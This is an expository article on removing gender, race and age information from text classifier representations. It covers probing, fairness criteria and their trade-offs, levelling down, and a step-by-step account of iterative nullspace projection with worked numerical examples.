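# Removing protected-attribute information from text representations: nullspace projection, adversarial training and the effect on minority-group accuracy

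## How text representations come to carry gender, race and age

A text classifier sorts documents into categories, such as film reviews into "positive" and "negative" or biographies by profession. Most current classifiers work in two stages. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns the document into a list of numbers, often several hundred long, called its representation. A simpler final layer then predicts the category from the representation. The representation tends to contain more information than this prediction requires, including the gender, race or age of the person who wrote the text or whom it describes. When a decision should not depend on such a property, the property is called a protected attribute. Over the past decade, researchers in natural language processing have developed methods for removing protected attributes from representations. They hope that a classifier with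 no access to a person's gender cannot treat men and women differently.

### Encoders, probes and guarded attributes

Suppose a recruiting tool's target task is to predict people's professions from short online biographies. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, write such a classifier as f(x) = W · enc(x). Here enc(x) is the representation of biography x, and W, the classification layer, is a matrix with one row of weights per profession. The classifier predicts the profession whose row gives the highest score. Because enc(x) is the only input to W, W cannot use gender if nothing in enc(x) indicates it.

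A second classifier, called a probe, tests whether enc(x) indicates gender. It receives the same vectors but predicts gender instead of profession. An attacker is a new probe trained after removal is finished. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, gave their attackers the finished vectors but no access to the encoder or the original text, and counted an attribute as leaked when the attacker beat chance on unseen examples. By this standard, 65% accuracy shows leakage on a sample with equal numbers of men and women, but 90% accuracy shows none on a sample of nurses who are nine-tenths female, because guessing "female" every time would be just as accurate.

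An attribute is guarded when no classifier of a specified kind can predict it better than chance. It is linearly guarded when that kind is linear, meaning that the classifier compares weighted sums of the vector's coordinates. A claim to have removed gender therefore means little unless we know which classifiers can no longer detect it. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied their removal method to word vectors, a linear classifier distinguished "male" from "female" words with 49.3% accuracy, but a small neural network with one hidden layer reached 85.0%. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, scored at chance on the same vectors.

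Linear guarding might look like enough for the biography classifier, since W is itself linear. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, showed that it need not be. They measure what a family of classifiers V can extract about an attribute Z from vectors X as

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X),

which is the lowest prediction loss the family can reach without X, minus the lowest it can reach with X. The vectors are guarded when the difference falls below some small ε. For a target task with two classes they prove, under certain assumptions, that the predictions of a linear classifier trained on guarded vectors also stay below ε. With more classes there is a counterexample. Put men in the upper-right and lower-left corners of a square and women in the other two corners. No straight line separates the men from the women, yet a four-class linear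 classifier can name the corner, and the corner gives away the gender completely. With dozens of professions to choose from, a biography classifier falls outside the protection of the two-class proof.

A high probe score does not show whether the classifier uses the attribute. Garg (2026) makes this point in *How High Is 0.6?* and also cautions about where such scores come from. Published probes had predicted users' gender from the internal states of a Llama-2 chat model with 94% accuracy. Garg reached 92% on the same conversations from counts of short word and letter sequences, without a language model. The conversations were synthetic and written to fit a stated gender, so the cues are probably stronger than in ordinary text. Still, the wording of a text can reveal gender before an encoder processes it, which is a problem for anyone trying to hide gender.

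### Deleting names and pronouns

The obvious remedy is to delete the words that state a person's gender. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Bias in Bios*, on a dataset that became a standard test bed for removal methods. They searched sixteen crawls of the web for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. The resulting dataset has 397,340 English biographies, ranging from 118,400 for professors to 1,406 for rappers. The job title in the first sentence is the label, the classifier receives the rest of the text, and a binary gender is assigned from the pronouns. Some pages were no longer online by 2020, and *Null It Out* uses the 393,423 biographies that remained.

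Both labels are rough. The gender label is based on pronouns and has only two values, which, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge, does not represent people who fit neither. The profession label is the first title in the biography, so a surgeon who teaches may be labelled a professor. It is also unclear whether the subjects wrote their own biographies, and people with online biographies differ from the workforce as a whole.

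For each profession, De-Arteaga and colleagues computed the true positive rate (TPR) of each gender, the share of actual members whom the classifier labels correctly, and subtracted the men's rate from the women's to get the TPR gap. With a representation based on word counts, the classifier correctly labelled 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones. As a result, women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those correctly labelled. In any profession, the ratio of women to men among those correctly labelled equals their ratio in the profession multiplied by TPR(women)/TPR(men), so a scarce gender with a lower TPR becomes scarcer still. The scarcer gender usually did have the lower TPR. Across professions, the correlation between the TPR gap and the share of women was 0.85 for word counts, 0.86 for averaged word vectors and 0.82 for a recurrent neural network.

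They then deleted first names along with *he*, *she*, *her*, *his*, *him*, *hers*, *himself*, *herself*, *mr*, *mrs* and *ms*, and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on professions stayed roughly the same and the gaps shrank. But the correlations fell only to 0.74, 0.71 and 0.74, and the classifier still tended to misclassify women in professions with few women.

Biographies can still reveal gender after they have been scrubbed of pronouns. On scrubbed biographies from 21 professions, a gender classifier reached 65.5% accuracy using word counts, and a neural network reached 68.2%. Each profession had equal numbers of men and women, so gender could not be guessed from the job. The network relied most on *women*, *husband*, *mother*, *woman* and *female*. The profession classifier also put more weight on *women* once the pronouns were gone, which suggests that the word served as a substitute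 for them. These words could be removed too, but so many ordinary words correlate with gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues judged deleting them all infeasible.

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tested how well deleting words hides gender in 348,000 résumés sent to American IT firms. They matched male and female applicants on experience, degree, field and skills, and scored gender prediction by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Deleting names, e-mail addresses and links lowered a word-based classifier's score from 0.85 to 0.78. Deleting words such as "salesman" and "waitress" lowered it to 0.75, and deleting hobbies as well made no further difference. A transformer, which can also use context and style, scored 0.82 on the same stripped text. By deleting the words that most helped the transformer, they could lower its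 score to about 0.7 before a model that predicts callbacks began to perform worse. Reaching 0.54 required deleting 40,000 features. These figures overstate how well deletion hides gender, because they did not retrain the gender classifier after each round, and a retrained one could have used the remaining words.

Scrubbing works when only the name reveals the protected attribute. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) audited language models that scored Japanese job candidates. Female candidates had a 0.139-point advantage when names were visible, and redacting the names removed 0.135 points of it. But the male and female applications differed only in the name, so redaction made them identical. Real biographies and résumés rarely differ only in the name.

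### Why an encoder keeps what the task does not need

In the biographies, gender and profession are correlated, so an encoder that learns one will learn some of the other. Encoders also carry protected attributes when the target task has no evident link to them, which is more surprising. Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders on tweets to predict sentiment, or whether a tweet addressed another user. They made every combination of label and attribute equally common, but their attacker classifiers still recovered race, gender and age at rates above chance (64.5% for race from the sentiment encoder, against 50% for guessing).

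Dialect explains much of how text representations come to carry race. The tweets came from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016), which collected 59.2 million geolocated messages from 2.8 million users in the United States. For each user, the researchers averaged the racial make-up of the census block groups, areas of 600 to 3,000 people, from which the messages were sent. They then fitted a statistical model that links words to demographic categories and can categorise a message by its words even when the neighbourhood suggests a different category. The model identified African-American English, a dialect with its own grammar and, online, its own spellings. "Iont", for "I don't", was about 930 times as likely in text of that category as elsewhere, and constructions like "I be tripping" were about 12 times as frequent as in the white-aligned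 tweets. An encoder that judges sentiment in both dialects has to register words that only one of them uses, and an ordinary training objective doesn't penalise it for representing the two dialects differently.

Elazar and Goldberg turned this corpus into the other common test bed. They kept tweets that the model assigned to African-American English or Standard American English with more than 80% confidence, and took the sentiment label from the emojis, which they deleted from the text. Both labels are imperfect measures of race and sentiment. Blodgett and colleagues call the census figures a "rough proxy", and note that not all African-Americans speak the dialect and not all its speakers are African-American. The model also used the words in the tweets to assign the category, so "race" in these data is easy to predict from text by construction, and unusually hard to remove. People also attach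 emojis loosely. For example, "You make me so angry, yet you make me so happy" was labeled negative.

Anyone who reuses a pretrained encoder also inherits the protected-attribute information it carries. DeepMoji is an encoder trained to predict emojis from 1.2 billion tweets, and an attacker could correctly predict race from its representations 84.7% of the time. Large language models carry such information too. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) found gender in the vectors of first names in four open models. They also inserted 470 names in turn into the same Bias in Bios texts. The predicted occupation for one dietitian's biography was "dietitian" with the names Ivory, Laquinta and Bonnie, but "personal trainer" with Duc, Hunter and Dakota. Only the name had changed, so the name caused the difference, which a probe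 alone could not establish. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) report that cues to race, gender and age in a user's writing change models' answers on medicine, law, politics, benefits and salaries.

Using a protected attribute helps a classifier most when the attribute correlates with the label in the training data. Elazar and Goldberg give the example of a set of CVs, half of them from managers, in which few of the managers are women. With the Twitter data, experimenters can set the strength of the correlation. If 80% of the happy tweets are in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones are in Standard American English, a classifier that sorted by dialect alone would be right 80% of the time. It would also identify every happy tweet in African-American English and none in Standard American English, a true positive rate (TPR) gap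 of 1. Trained classifiers shift partway toward this result. When Ravfogel and colleagues raised the share from 50% to 80% in *Null It Out*, accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.84 and the TPR gap from 0.19 to 0.45. The gap of 0.19 at an even split suggests that unequal treatment has sources besides correlation. The classifier may detect sentiment less accurately in one of the dialects.

### From one gender direction to many

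Research on removal first grew rapidly with word vectors, which represent single words and are learned from the words that appear near them in large corpora. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took ten word pairs such as *she*–*he* and *mother*–*father* and computed the difference between the vectors in each pair. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to get a single gender direction g. To neutralise a word such as *nurse*, with vector w, they subtracted its component along g, leaving w − (w · g)g, and rescaled the result to length one. They then equalised pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*, adjusting them so that every neutralised word was equally far from both. They recognised that gender also affects the distances among neutral words, and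 attributed 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball* to it.

Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) showed that much of this indirect association remains after one direction is subtracted from the word vectors. The subtraction barely changes the distances between most pairs of words, so *nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he* but is still close to *receptionist* and *caregiver*. When an algorithm sorted the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters, the clusters matched the words' original gender association in 92.5% of cases, compared with 99.9% before the subtraction. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original association of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25%. Parasurama and Sedoc found a similarly small effect on résumés, where applying the 2016 method to the vectors lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.67.

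In one of the models An and colleagues studied, the component along a single direction predicted the gender of a name about as well as the whole vector did (75.2% against 75.5%). Other directions may also encode gender, because this comparison doesn't show how well the rest of the vector would predict it alone.

Later methods learn from data what to remove. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg tested adversarial training, in which the encoder learns its target task while a probe is trained alongside it to predict the attribute, and the encoder is updated to make the probe fail. Their attacker classifiers could still recover some of the information that the training was meant to remove. *Null It Out*, published by Ravfogel and colleagues in 2020, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which returns to subtracting directions but finds them by training one linear probe after another. A linear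 classifier predicted gender from a set of word vectors with 80.7% accuracy after ten hand-picked gender directions were removed, compared with 54.4% after ten learned directions were removed.

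## Deciding what the removal is meant to achieve

When a gender probe's accuracy falls to chance, gender has become hard to recover from the vectors. The people who run a recruiting tool usually want more than that, such as a tool that shortlists women and men at the same rate, or one that recognises female surgeons as reliably as male ones. A method that achieves one of these goals can move the classifier away from the other.

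### Measures of unequal treatment

In a hypothetical test set of biographies of 100 men and 100 women, a classifier decides whether each one describes a surgeon. The share of surgeons in each group, called its base rate, is 0.7 for men and 0.3 for women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons labelled "surgeon" (true positives, TP) | 63 | 21 |
| Surgeons missed (false negatives, FN) | 7 | 9 |
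| Others labelled "surgeon" (false positives, FP) | 6 | 7 |
| Others correctly rejected (true negatives, TN) | 24 | 63 |

Let Y be the true label, Ŷ the prediction (1 for "surgeon", 0 otherwise) and A the protected attribute. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) sets out the usual criteria, each of which requires some rate to be equal in the two groups.

| Criterion | Rate that must be equal | From the counts | Men | Women |
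|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ = 1 given A) | (TP + FP) / all | 69% | 28% |
| Equal opportunity | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1 and A), the true positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 70% |
| Equalised odds | the TPR, and also P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0 and A), the false positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) for the FPR | 90% and 20% | 70% and 10% |
| Accuracy parity | P(Ŷ = Y given A) | (TP + TN) / all | 87% | 84% |

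The classifier misses 30% of the female surgeons and 10% of the male ones, so the TPR gap, which measures the departure from equal opportunity, is −20 points. The accuracies differ by only 3 points because most of the women are not surgeons, and correctly rejecting them raises the accuracy for women. The classifier violates demographic parity by 41 points, but a perfect classifier would violate it by 40 because the base rates differ.

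Predictive parity compares how often positive predictions are right for each group. In this example, they are right 91% of the time for men (63 of 69) and 75% for women (21 of 28). Zhao and Gordon cite Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 theorem that an imperfect yes-or-no classifier cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds when base rates differ. Some choice among the criteria is therefore unavoidable even before any information is removed.

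With 28 professions, researchers treat each profession as its own yes-or-no question and get 28 TPR gaps. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, combine them into a root mean square over the set of professions C:

Gap_RMS = √( (1/|C|) · Σ_c (TPR_women,c − TPR_men,c)² ).

Ravfogel and colleagues use the same score to judge INLP on biographies. Gaps of −20, +10 and +10 points average out to zero, but their root mean square is 14 points. Romanov and colleagues chose the score because squaring also gives large gaps more weight, and they report the largest single gap as well. The score discards the signs of the gaps, so it cannot show which gender did better. It also weights every profession equally, so the few rappers in Bias in Bios count as much as the many professors. In a profession with few women, chance alone produces a gap, which raises the score because squared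 gaps cannot cancel out.

### What a hidden attribute guarantees

Let Z be the representation and A the protected attribute. Hiding A completely means making Z independent of A, so that if A is gender, the vectors of men and women have the same distribution. Any classifier that predicts from Z alone, including one trained later, then assigns each label at the same rate to both groups and so satisfies demographic parity. Linear guarding guarantees only a weaker, linear version of demographic parity.

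If some leakage remains, the guarantee weakens gradually. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) proved in *Provably Fair Representations* that no classifier on Z can have a parity gap above 2α − 1, where α is the balanced accuracy of the best possible attacker (the average of its accuracies on the two groups). This holds because an attacker can use any classifier's predictions to guess the group. Someone who guesses "man" whenever the surgeon classifier predicts "surgeon", and "woman" otherwise, is right about 69% of the men and 72% of the women. That is a balanced accuracy of 70.5%, and 2 × 0.705 − 1 equals the classifier's parity gap of 0.41. If the best attacker reaches only 56%, no classifier can have a gap above 0.12.

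However, the bound depends on the best possible attacker, and an auditor can test only with attackers that someone has trained. McNamara and colleagues point out that a company interested only in accuracy has an incentive to test with a weak one. Representations that seem fair on one task can also fail on another. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) trained supposedly fair representations with one label and then used them to predict others. On a health dataset, they produced larger parity gaps than an ordinary representation for some weakly related labels. True independence from the protected attribute would have ruled this out, so the methods had not achieved it.

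Equalised odds instead requires Z to be independent of A among people with the same label. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, stress that such a representation may still reveal the group. Suppose Z recorded only whether a person is a surgeon. Every classifier on it would satisfy equalised odds, yet an attacker who guessed "man" for surgeons and "woman" for everyone else would be right 70% of the time. When Petersen and colleagues simulated groups with different disease rates, the diseases alone identified a patient's group more accurately as the number of diseases grew. A good classifier for 28 professions with very different shares of women will likewise leak gender through its correct predictions.

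Can a representation satisfy both conditions? Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, answer with an identity that follows from the law of total probability. Writing p for the base rate and m and w for men and women, it reads, for a yes-or-no prediction,

parity gap = p_m · (TPR_m − TPR_w) + (1 − p_m) · (FPR_m − FPR_w) + (p_m − p_w) · (TPR_w − FPR_w).

In the surgeon example, this is 0.41 = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6. Demographic parity requires the left side to be zero, and equalised odds requires the first two terms on the right to be zero, leaving (p_m − p_w) · (TPR_w − FPR_w) = 0. If the base rates differ, TPR must equal FPR. The classifier is then useless because it labels surgeons and non-surgeons "surgeon" equally often. The same argument applies to whole representations.

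A useful classifier can partly satisfy both conditions, and Matsui Smola and Smola also derive the trade-off. To keep a difference of 0.6 between TPR and FPR when base rates differ by 0.4 between groups, the parity gap plus the larger of the between-group gaps in TPR and FPR must be at least 0.24. They trained three kinds of fair encoder, one of them adversarial, on income and criminal-justice records. Most kept much less predictive signal than this limit allows, so the limit explains only part of the signal they lost.

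Balanced data remove the conflict between the criteria but do not make them equivalent. Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that when labels and groups are fully balanced, as in their tweets, a guarded representation guarantees demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity. Only demographic parity follows. With equal base rates, the last term of the identity is zero, but the TPR and FPR differences can still cancel each other. Suppose Z is a single yes-or-no signal that matches the true label for 90% of one group and 60% of the other, with half of each group positive. The signal is "yes" for exactly half of each group, so it reveals nothing about group membership. A classifier that follows it has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 in one group, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the other. On balanced data, equalised odds implies demographic parity, but the converse does not hold.

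In that example the attribute is perfectly hidden, yet one group's accuracy is 30 percentage points lower than the other's. Equalised odds would rule out this gap, but it would still allow poor accuracy for both groups, because a classifier that guesses at random satisfies it.

### The price of parity when base rates differ

Zhao and Gordon proved a lower limit on the errors that demographic parity forces. Suppose the classifier gives both groups the positive label at the same rate q. In a group with base rate p, the share of positive predictions differs from the share of actual positives by |p − q|, so at least that fraction of the group must receive a wrong label. Adding the two groups gives

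Err_m + Err_w ≥ |p_m − q| + |p_w − q| ≥ |p_m − p_w|.

With base rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 0.4, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.2 or more. A better encoder or more data cannot lower these bounds.

The choice of q determines how the errors are divided between men and women. At q = 0.5, the best possible classifier rejects 20 of the 70 male surgeons and accepts 20 women who are not surgeons, so its error rate is 20% in each group. At q = 0.7, it classifies every man correctly but misclassifies 40% of the women. If women made up only a tenth of the data, the overall error would be 20% at q = 0.5 and 4% at q = 0.7. Training that minimises overall error under a parity constraint would therefore tend to concentrate the errors in the smaller group.

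When parity is only approximate, the lower limit falls by the size of the remaining parity gap. Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on 1994 census records, predicting whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year (31.0% of the men did, and 11.3% of the women). At the heaviest adversarial weight, the parity gap fell from 0.189 to 0.028, while the sum of the two error rates rose from 0.275 to 0.360. The difference between the error rates barely changed, from 0.115 to 0.112. These figures imply that errors rose from about 19.5% to 23.6% for men and from about 8% to 12.4% for women. A weight one-tenth as large had already reduced the parity gap to 0.032, with error rates summing to 0.295, so the heavier weight increased errors for both groups and barely improved parity. The data are tabular, and text may behave differently, but the lower limit applies to any input.

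Hiding the attribute can also bring the groups' accuracies closer together, under conditions that Zhao and Gordon identify. They bound the difference in error rates by the sum of three quantities: the unpredictability of the labels in each group, the distance between the groups' representations, and the disagreement between the best prediction rules for the two groups. Removal reduces only the distance. If a word expresses praise in one dialect and complaint in another, the best rules disagree, and a sentiment classifier that cannot detect the dialect will misclassify the word's sentiment for one group or the other.

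### When hiding the attribute is the right goal

Petersen and colleagues doubt that demographically invariant representations are desirable in medical imaging, and say their analysis applies to other fields too. Their simplest example is breast cancer. Men and women get it at different rates, so a correct classifier must detect it at different rates, and its representation will therefore reveal sex. Balancing the training data so that both groups have the same disease rate answers this objection, but patients with the same label can still differ. If sick patients in one group tend to have more severe disease, an encoder can give the groups identical distributions only by mapping patients of different severity to the same vector, depending on their group. It then treats similar patients from different groups differently. Requiring equal error rates directly would not force the encoder to do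 this.

Petersen and colleagues add that a representation that reveals the group may even help. An encoder that learns the physical traits relevant to a diagnosis can place a patient of mixed ancestry between the usual categories, whereas a model that takes race as an input needs a single category. They call this an idealised view. They recommend checking performance in each subgroup, collecting more data on badly served groups and looking for biased labels.

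The argument is strongest where the attribute is legitimately relevant to the answer, as sex is in cancer screening. But in hiring, an employer may hold that gender should play no part in a decision even if it would improve the prediction, and so accept the lost accuracy. Demographic parity also has an advantage when past discrimination shaped the labels. A TPR gap is calculated by treating the labels as correct, so if a firm promoted too few women, a classifier can close the gap and still reproduce the firm's decisions. McNamara and colleagues note that measures which ignore the historical labels may suit such cases better. Petersen and colleagues themselves accept that parity may be a reasonable aim when the decision allocates a scarce resource.

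Removal also makes sense when the person who hides the attribute does not control how the data are later used. McNamara and colleagues imagine a credit bureau that cleans data, a bank that trains a lending model on them and a government authority that oversees both. The bureau need not know what the bank will predict, because if the cleaned data are independent of the attribute, so are the predictions of any classifier that uses only those data. The bureau could not guarantee equalised odds in this way, because that criterion depends on the labels of each task.

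The case for removal is narrower when the goal is better predictions. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that removal cannot be both effective and harmless if the test data resemble the training data. They assume that an ordinary encoder keeps only information that helps it predict the label, so removing the attribute either lowers accuracy or, if the encoder never kept it, changes nothing. This assumption is idealised. Real encoders may retain information they don't use, and removing that would not reduce accuracy, but it would not improve it either.

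The proof does not rule out gains when the link between attribute and label is spurious and disappears once the classifier is in use. Jones and colleagues tested this case by corrupting one group's training data in five sets of medical images and evaluating on clean data. Adversarial removal helped that group only when the corruption affected the images, rather than the labels or the number of cases, and the attribute was easy to predict from the images. For text, this suggests asking before any removal whether the correlation in the training data will persist when the classifier is used. For a recruiting tool trained on current biographies, the correlation will probably be much the same in future ones.

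### Two meanings of "minority accuracy"

Claims that removal helps "the minority" can refer to two sets of people. One is the disadvantaged group, the demographic group for which the classifier was less accurate before removal. The other is people with a rare combination of label and attribute, such as male nurses or female surgeons, whom some papers also call the minority group.

A dataset can contain rare combinations of label and protected attribute without having a minority group. Elazar and Goldberg built one in which men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, and women wrote the rest. Each gender wrote half the tweets, but positive tweets by women and negative tweets by men each make up only a tenth of the data. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of the common combinations and 55% of the rare ones. Its accuracy is 87% for both men and women, but its TPR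 for positive tweets is 40 points lower for women. A method that raises accuracy on the rare combinations will narrow that gap, but overall accuracy for women may not improve if accuracy on their negative tweets drops.

The group for which a classifier is less accurate need not be small or socially disadvantaged either. In Zhao and Gordon's census data, men were about two-thirds of the sample, and the error rate for them was more than twice the rate for women, probably because a much larger share of women fell below the income threshold and were easy to classify. A claim that minority accuracy rose therefore means little unless it specifies which people are in the minority and whether the classifier was less accurate for them beforehand.

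### Narrower gaps that help nobody

Suppose one group makes up 90% of the data and another makes up 10%, and a classifier is 90% accurate on the first and 75% accurate on the second. After an intervention, the accuracies are 80% and 74%. Both groups are worse off, and overall accuracy has dropped from 88.5% to 79.4%. But the gap has shrunk from 15 points to 6, so a table that reports only gaps would make the intervention look like a success.

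This is levelling down, and Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why it is so common. Equality criteria require two rates to match but do not fix the level at which they match. Changing the predictions the classifier is least sure of, in both groups, makes the rates match with the least loss of overall accuracy. In their example, a cancer-screening system misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white ones. Relabelling some uncertain Black patients as high risk catches more of their cancers. Once the limit on accuracy loss prevents further relabelling, the remaining gap can close only if the system misses more cancers among white patients, which does not help Black patients.

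Removal carries a further risk because it aims to prevent a classifier from inferring group membership. When a classifier can infer membership, a fairness constraint can direct changes towards the group that needs them. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that without that information, the gap between groups may shrink because performance rises or falls for everyone, with no assurance that the disadvantaged group gains.

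The problem also occurs in deployed systems. Meta changed how it delivers advertisements to comply with a legal settlement, and *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change reduced the disparities the settlement measured. The change also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would keep gap measures as a warning sign but make a minimum rate for each group the target. If the minimum is 80% accuracy, the invented classifier fails both before the intervention (90% and 75%) and after it (80% and 74%). A classifier that scored 88% and 80% would pass, although its 8-point gap is wider than the 6-point gap left by levelling down.

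## Running iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) makes a protected attribute linearly guarded. It does not aim directly at equal rates between groups, or at a minimum rate for each. Ravfogel and colleagues designed it for vectors that an encoder has already produced, so it can be used on an encoder that nobody is able or willing to retrain. It takes a set of vectors with an attribute value for each, such as the gender of the person described, and produces a single matrix P. Multiplying a vector by P removes the directions that linear probes used to predict the attribute. The procedure has four steps:

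1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute from the vectors.
2. Build the matrix that projects onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors to which the probe gives a score of zero.
3. Multiply every vector by that matrix.
4. Train a new probe on the projected vectors and repeat, until no probe beats guessing or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

### One round in two dimensions

Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates and the trained probe has weights w = (0.6, 0.8). The probe scores a vector x as w · x and predicts "woman" if the score is positive and "man" if it is negative. Because w has length one, the score is also the size of x's component along w. The vector (5, 0) scores 3, so its component along w is 3w = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting this leaves (3.2, −2.4), which the probe scores as 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0.

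One matrix performs this subtraction for every point:

P = I − wwᵀ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] − [[0.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]] = [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]].

All the projected points lie on the line through the origin perpendicular to w, so the probe gives them the same score. If the attribute has more than two values, the probe has one row of weights per value, and the projection removes the components along all the rows.

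The projection moves each vector to the nearest point in the nullspace, which limits the damage. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that one round shrinks the distance between two vectors by no more than the difference between their probe scores. For example, the points (5, 0) and (0, 5) score 3 and 4, and the distance between them falls only from 7.07 to 7. The points (3, 4) and (−3, −4) score 5 and −5, and both land on the origin. Texts with similar scores therefore stay almost as far apart as before, and texts that differ only in their score end up with the same vector. The bound covers only one round, and the losses can add up over hundreds of rounds.

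### Why one round is not enough

The projected points can still differ along the line that remains. The point (5, 0) lands four units from the origin, and (0, 5) lands three units away on the opposite side, at (−2.4, 1.8). If women's vectors tended to land on the first side and men's on the second, a new probe could separate the two groups. In two dimensions, a second round would reduce every vector to zero, but vectors with hundreds of coordinates can go through many rounds before that happens.

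After INLP removes the direction used by the best linear probe, a second probe can sometimes still predict the attribute better than chance. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. Let S and N be independent standard normal variables, let the sign of S determine the attribute, and let the vector be (S + N, N). The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first and recovers S exactly, so INLP removes the direction (1, −1). The sum of the two coordinates, S + 2N, remains, and a second probe could use it to guess the attribute correctly about 65% of the time. The second round then removes everything that is left. Deleting the first coordinate at the start would have hidden the attribute completely and kept N.

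The direction that best predicts an attribute is thus not always the best one to remove. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear regression and concludes that INLP may remove more dimensions than necessary. Support vector machines, the probes that INLP's designers used most, have a further weakness. They maximize the gap between two classes, so the points at the edges of the classes determine the direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) points out that most of the points may lie further inside, where the two classes can remain easy to separate after the projection.

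### How the rounds combine

A later projection could in principle undo an earlier one. If the first probe has weights (1, 0), the first round sets every first coordinate to zero. If the second probe then had weights (0.6, 0.8), its projection would move (0, 5) to (−2.4, 1.8), and the first probe would work again.

This cannot happen when the probe directions are at right angles to each other. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that they are, for an attribute with two values, if each probe starts from zero weights and trains by stochastic gradient descent on a convex loss. Each training step changes the weights by a multiple of one training vector. After the first round, every training vector is at right angles to w₁, and so is any sum of their multiples, including the second probe's weights w₂. It follows that

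P₂P₁ = (I − w₂w₂ᵀ)(I − w₁w₁ᵀ) = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ,

because the remaining term contains w₂ · w₁, which is zero. The order of the two projections makes no difference, and applying the product twice has the same effect as applying it once. The product is therefore itself a projection, onto the vectors that both probes score as zero. The same argument extends to any number of rounds.

On a computer, rounding errors build up when hundreds of matrices are multiplied together. The published implementation instead keeps a running sum of the projections onto the probes' own directions,

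Q = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + … + wₙwₙᵀ,

with each w scaled to length one. In every round it computes the projection onto the nullspace of Q and applies it to the original vectors. This works because x · Qx is the sum of the squared probe scores of x. Squares cannot cancel, so Q maps x to zero only if every probe scores x as zero. The method gives a valid projection even when the probes are not exactly at right angles.

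Each round removes one dimension if the attribute has two values. BERT-base vectors have 768 dimensions, so 300 rounds leave at least 468. If the attribute has k values, a round can remove up to k dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT. For a property with 45 values, they counted 900 removed directions, which is more than the number of dimensions in the vectors. Many of these directions must have overlapped, because the number of independent dimensions fell by 440, from 760 to 320. Two later methods, mean projection and LEACE, removed 37 and 34 dimensions on the same task.

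### What INLP did to word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words. They ranked the words by their component along the difference between *he* and *she*, and took the 7,500 most male, the 7,500 most female and 7,500 neutral ones. They then ran 35 rounds of INLP, using a support vector machine to separate the three groups. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words fell from 100% to the 49.3% reported earlier, while the small neural network still reached 85.0%.

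The perfect score at the start is unsurprising, since a single direction had defined the labels. The experiment also shows that many other directions predict the same labels, which helps explain why removing ten learned directions hid gender better than removing ten hand-picked ones (54.4% linear accuracy against 80.7%). INLP had some advantage in this comparison because it trained on the kind of labels used in the test, and because a three-way probe can remove more than one direction per round. Still, the gap is large, and it supports the designers' view that word vectors carry gender in ways people would not think to list.

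Several other signs of gender disappeared. When an algorithm sorted the most gendered words into two clusters, the overlap between clusters and gender fell from 100% to 0.31%. Men's and women's names no longer differed significantly in their association with words for career and family, or for art and science. Before projection, the nearest neighbours of *robert* were *richard*, *william* and *james*. Afterwards they included *pattinson*, and those of *sophia* included *hagia*.

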